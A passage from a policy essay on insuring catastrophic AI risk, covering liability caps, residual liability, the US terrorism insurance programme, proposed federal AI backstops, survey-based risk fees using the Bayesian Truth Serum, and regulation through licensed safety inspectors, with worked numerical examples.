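Trout answers the objection that the cap favors developers by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. With compulsory insurance and a cap well above a developer's assets, victims could collect more than they can now. For a company with $50 billion in assets, a $200 billion cap would be high enough, but nobody sells the $150 billion of insurance needed to cover the difference.

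If the law instead set the cap at the amount of cover available, it could leave victims worse off. A cap of $16 billion, about what Price-Anderson provides, would let a developer with $131 billion keep $115 billion that victims might otherwise have claimed.

Trout also argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits, doing less would be a good result.

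Some scholars favor residual liability, under which, as Trout and colleagues describe it, the rest of the industry would pay the part of a loss that the responsible developer cannot. If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $50 billion, four other companies splitting the remainder equally would owe $12.5 billion each. Each would then have a strong reason to watch its competitors. But a careful developer could owe billions for an accident it had no power to prevent, unless the law also gave it some right to inspect or object.

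### The US terrorism insurance programme

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought terrorism cover back after the September 11 attacks. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer it, customers can decline it, and the US Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

Under the rules in force since 2020, the Treasury pays only if it has certified the attack as terrorism and insurers' total losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $700 million of claims would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, and the government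 would pay the other $400 million.

Insurers pay no premium for this protection, although the Treasury can recover money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, but they don't say how much. The programme has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). With no payments to study, evidence of moral hazard would have to come from how insurers and property owners behave.

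Congress approved the programme for three years but has renewed it four times. In 2026 both chambers passed seven-year extensions with different thresholds, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*. The House then passed the Senate's bill on 8 December, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*. If President Trump signs it, the programme will run until 2034 instead of expiring at the end of 2027.

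A brief lapse in December 2014 showed how much the market still relied on the government. Terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically, and cover became effectively unavailable nationwide, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Crapo was arguing for renewal, but it is striking that insurers had kept the exclusions ready for 12 years.

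The programme might already cover some AI disasters. CSIS notes that it applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which could include an attack carried out with AI. It would not cover losses from an accidental fault in a widely used model.

### Plans for an AI backstop

Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model to the terrorism model because it makes the industry pay before the taxpayer. CSIS describes a version that starts with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars and then the federal government. Trout and colleagues suggest that a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds could supply some of the private money.

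For the largest losses, the government would still bear most of the cost. Suppose the industry pool holds $20 billion and the tax error described earlier costs the customers of 2,000 deployers $200 billion. Five developers would pay $4 billion each, and the government would be left with about $180 billion, or 90% of the loss.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government could ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or regular premiums. It could also give insurers information that no private tester could produce, such as summary scores from its classified tests of how much a model helps people to build biological weapons.

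CSIS would prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents and a map of what insurers now exclude. The law would have to define the kind of model failure it covered, set the total loss that triggered payment and name the official who certified it. Otherwise, CSIS warns, lawsuits over the definition could take up the programme's first decade.

In May 2026 the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. But a backstop can make companies less careful before anyone claims on it, as Trout and colleagues say happened with terrorism.

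The danger depends largely on what the government charges. The developer in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and spending $500 million on precautions would cut that chance to 0.2%. If the developer's liability stops at $20 billion and the backstop is free, the precautions save it only $160 million a year in expected liability, so it will not pay for them. If the government charges the expected cost of everything above $20 billion, the fee is $9.8 billion without the precautions and $1.96 billion with them. The precautions would then save the developer about $8 billion a year in fees and expected liability, so it would take them.

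Governments have not always charged this way. The early nuclear programme set each plant's indemnity fee in proportion to its maximum power. As Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the fee could affect how large a plant an operator chose to build, but gave the operator no reason to run it more safely.

### Pricing a disaster by survey

Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme for developers whose models exceed a threshold of "effective compute", the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

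Developers have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which people give their own view and predict how others will answer. Answers earn more if they turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose respondents predict on average that 20% of the group will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% actually do. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about +0.41. Respondents expected 80% to give the opposite answer, but only 70% did, so it scores the logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest answer has the best expected score as long as most other people are honest.

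The government could also leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. A developer that understated the risk would then reduce only its competitors' fees. Developers could still agree to lie, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

This method rewards sincere answers, which are not always correct. If most experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low even if they answer honestly. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

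Some of the money would go to safety research, under a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of all contributions)²

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula encourages developers to support research that helps all of them, but it also gives them a reason to invent extra contributors.

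Trout calls the scheme insurance but also compares it to a tax on harm, and for the risk of human extinction it would be only a tax.

### Preventing the harm instead

Compensation is a poor remedy for mass deaths and no remedy for extinction, which is a strong argument for preventing some risks by regulation. A fee discourages dangerous conduct but doesn't forbid it, so a developer convinced that its next model would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay the $9.8 billion and release it without the precaution. A regulator could block the release until the precaution was in place.

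The regulator might also need less exact information to require a precaution than to set a fee. To set the right fee, the government has to know whether the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is, say, 1% or 0.1%. It can require the $500 million precaution if it is confident that the precaution lowers that chance by more than 0.05 percentage points, because 0.05% of $1 trillion is $500 million.

But the regulator has to know which precaution to require, and developers usually understand their systems better than the regulator does. Trout and colleagues add that detailed rules tend to come too early or too late for a new technology. Trout hopes that insurers, with their own money at risk, would help discover which precautions work, and that regulators could then require those precautions.

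The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, would require some developers of the most advanced models to hire a government-licensed organisation to check their safety measures every six months, according to CSIS. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose report was funded by the group that developed the idea of these inspectors, replies that the government would license them, whereas nobody effectively licensed the rating agencies. Licensing should help, but an inspector who refuses to pass a developer could still lose that developer as a customer.

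Inspectors will also miss some dangers, and a safety rule provides no compensation for people harmed when it fails. American nuclear plants therefore need both an operating licence and insurance.
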